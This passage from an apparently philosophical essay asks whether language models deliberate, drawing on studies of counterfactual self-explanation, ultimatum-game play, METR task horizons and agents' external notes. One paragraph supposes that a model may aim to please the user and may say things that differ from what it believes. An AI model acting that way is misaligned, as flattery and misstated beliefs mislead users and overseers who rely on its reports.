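Text can also influence an answer without being a reason for it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to solve a problem, rewrite it so that it would have a different answer, and then solve the new version. In one example, the rewritten problem was supposed to have the answer 25, but its correct answer was 22. The models' answers to the rewritten problems depended heavily on whether the original answer and the request to rewrite were still in the context, though neither was a reason to favor any particular answer to the new problem.

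Researchers could test this directly by changing the figures in a model's reasoning before it finishes. If they replaced the tunnel's 37 minutes with 24 and the model still recommended the bridge, it might be ignoring the figures, or it might have noticed that 24 was a mistake. To find out which, they could also change the travel times in the question so that 24 was correct. A model that chose by comparing the times should then recommend the tunnel.

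### Saying what would have changed the decision

It would be easier to find out how models decide if they could tell us. For example, a model might predict heart disease in a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure is 135. If a doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, the model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. The doctor can check this by describing the same patient in a new conversation, with a blood pressure of 110.

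In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education, so Mayne and colleagues could ask a model about every possible combination (1,600 to 1,936 per task) and find exactly where its prediction changed.

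They first asked each model for any change that would have reversed its prediction. The models usually succeeded, but made far bigger changes than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. Similarly, if Ana said she would have taken the bus if it had been free, empty and extremely fast, she would probably be right, but her answer would tell us little about why she took the train.

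When Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average success rate across models fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results. "Overshoot" is how far a successful change went beyond the minimum needed, as a share of the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

| Task | Overshoot when asked for any change | Overshoot when asked for the smallest change | Found the smallest change when asked for it |
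|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 26% |
| House price | 42% | 1% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 18% |

No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task, and models that wrote out their reasoning had no clear advantage. Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, 91% of the changes that had originally failed did so in all 50.

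These results show that the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, gave unreliable accounts of their own decisions. They don't show that the models hadn't compared alternatives. Predicting whether someone has heart disease isn't a choice between courses of action, and may need only the kind of categorisation that Buckner describes. Omar chose by comparing journey times, so he can use the same figures to work out that he would switch to the tunnel if the chance of closure rose above a half. If a model recommends the bridge and predicts that it would switch at a half, we have to rerun it with different chances of closure to check.

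### Plans in games

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of planning in what models do. They consider a view, close to dispositionalism, that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. They think producing text offers enough choices to count as acting, since a person could have beliefs and desires even if she acted only by writing.

Their main example is a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but as a responder it asked for less if it had previously been the proposer.

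Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory with other players, though they don't regard it as decisive. A player is comparing alternatives if she raises her offer because she has worked out that the other player would reject a lower one. But playing the responder also puts text about acceptable offers in the model's context, which might raise its next offer without any comparison. It would be better evidence of a plan if the model's offers tracked changes we made to what the other player would accept.

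They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in the prompt produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to beat you even if another instance of the same model, writing you a poem, has no interest in chess. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different behaviour, and that what the model says often differs from what it believes.

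The second reply is hard to test, because almost any output might be an attempt to please somebody. The first is more useful here, because an instance that keeps the same goal while it considers each move can compare those moves, even if no other instance shares the goal.

### Sixteen hours of work

Evidence about longer plans comes from models working as agents that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR reported a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

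An agent that forgot what it was doing every few minutes would be unlikely to do this well. The weights may contain the ability to make and follow plans, but they don't change during the task, so the agent must keep the plan itself somewhere else. It could be in the context or in an external record such as a to-do list.

Shea explains why an external record is useful. A basic neural network stores what it has learned in its connections, so learning something new can damage what it learned before. A separate memory lets a system add new information without disturbing the old. Some game-playing systems that Shea describes also use such a memory to compare actions. In a new situation, the system looks up similar ones and estimates the value of each possible action from the rewards that followed it in those cases.

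But an agent may not need a plan if it can tell from the work what to do next. Someone painting a fence can see which boards are still bare. Similarly, an agent repairing a program could run the tests, fix the first failure and repeat until they all pass. It would need to keep the goal of repairing the program, but the user's instructions already state that goal.

Long tasks are better evidence of a plan when an early decision matters later and can't be inferred from the unfinished work. An agent might decide at the start to keep an old file format because another team still uses it. If it passes up a tempting change to that format hours later, and would have made the change without the earlier decision, then the decision still guides its work. Even then, the agent may have adopted the first idea it wrote down without comparing formats.

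### Is the record only a notebook?

If Omar writes "tunnel" in his diary, the diary isn't committed to taking the tunnel. One might object that the same is true of an agent's to-do list, and that a system that depends on a list has no commitments of its own.

However, people also deliberate on paper. An engineer comparing two designs for a bridge can't keep every load in her head, so she fills pages with calculations. She is still deliberating, even though she couldn't do it without the pages, because her choice depends on the figures and she stops relying on an assumption when she crosses it out. If an agent used its notes this way, they would be part of its deliberation in the same sense. If it chose first and wrote the notes to match, it would be doing what Ana does when she writes her two columns for her husband.

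If the engineer lost her notes, she would still remember roughly which design was ahead and why, whereas an instance that lost its context and files would retain whatever general knowledge of steel is in its weights but nothing about this bridge. That makes the agent more fragile and easier to mislead, since anyone who alters the file may alter the plan. But it isn't a reason to deny that the agent is deliberating while it has the notes. A person with severe amnesia could compare two routes with pencil and paper, even if she would remember neither the next day.

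### How long does a plan have to last?

Some philosophers might say that an agent whose plan disappears at the end of a run was never committed to anything. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. To be an agent, a system must learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers, so on this view they may lack desires of their own.

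Deliberation doesn't seem to require such desires. A taxi driver who works out the quickest way to her passenger's meeting is deliberating, though she doesn't care about the meeting and will forget it by evening. She has to keep the same goal while comparing routes. If she judged one by its speed and the other by its scenery, she would make a mistake like Omar's when he uses two different chances of closure. She then needs to remember the route she chose until she arrives.

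A plan kept in force within a single run can therefore be enough, unless the run ends before the deliberation does. Suppose an agent assesses the bridge using a 0.2 chance of closure, runs out of room in its context, and leaves notes for a new run that will assess the tunnel. If the agent writes down only that the bridge takes 28 minutes, the new run might put the chance of closure at 0.6 and make Omar's mistake. To compare the routes properly, the new run also needs the 0.2 estimate.
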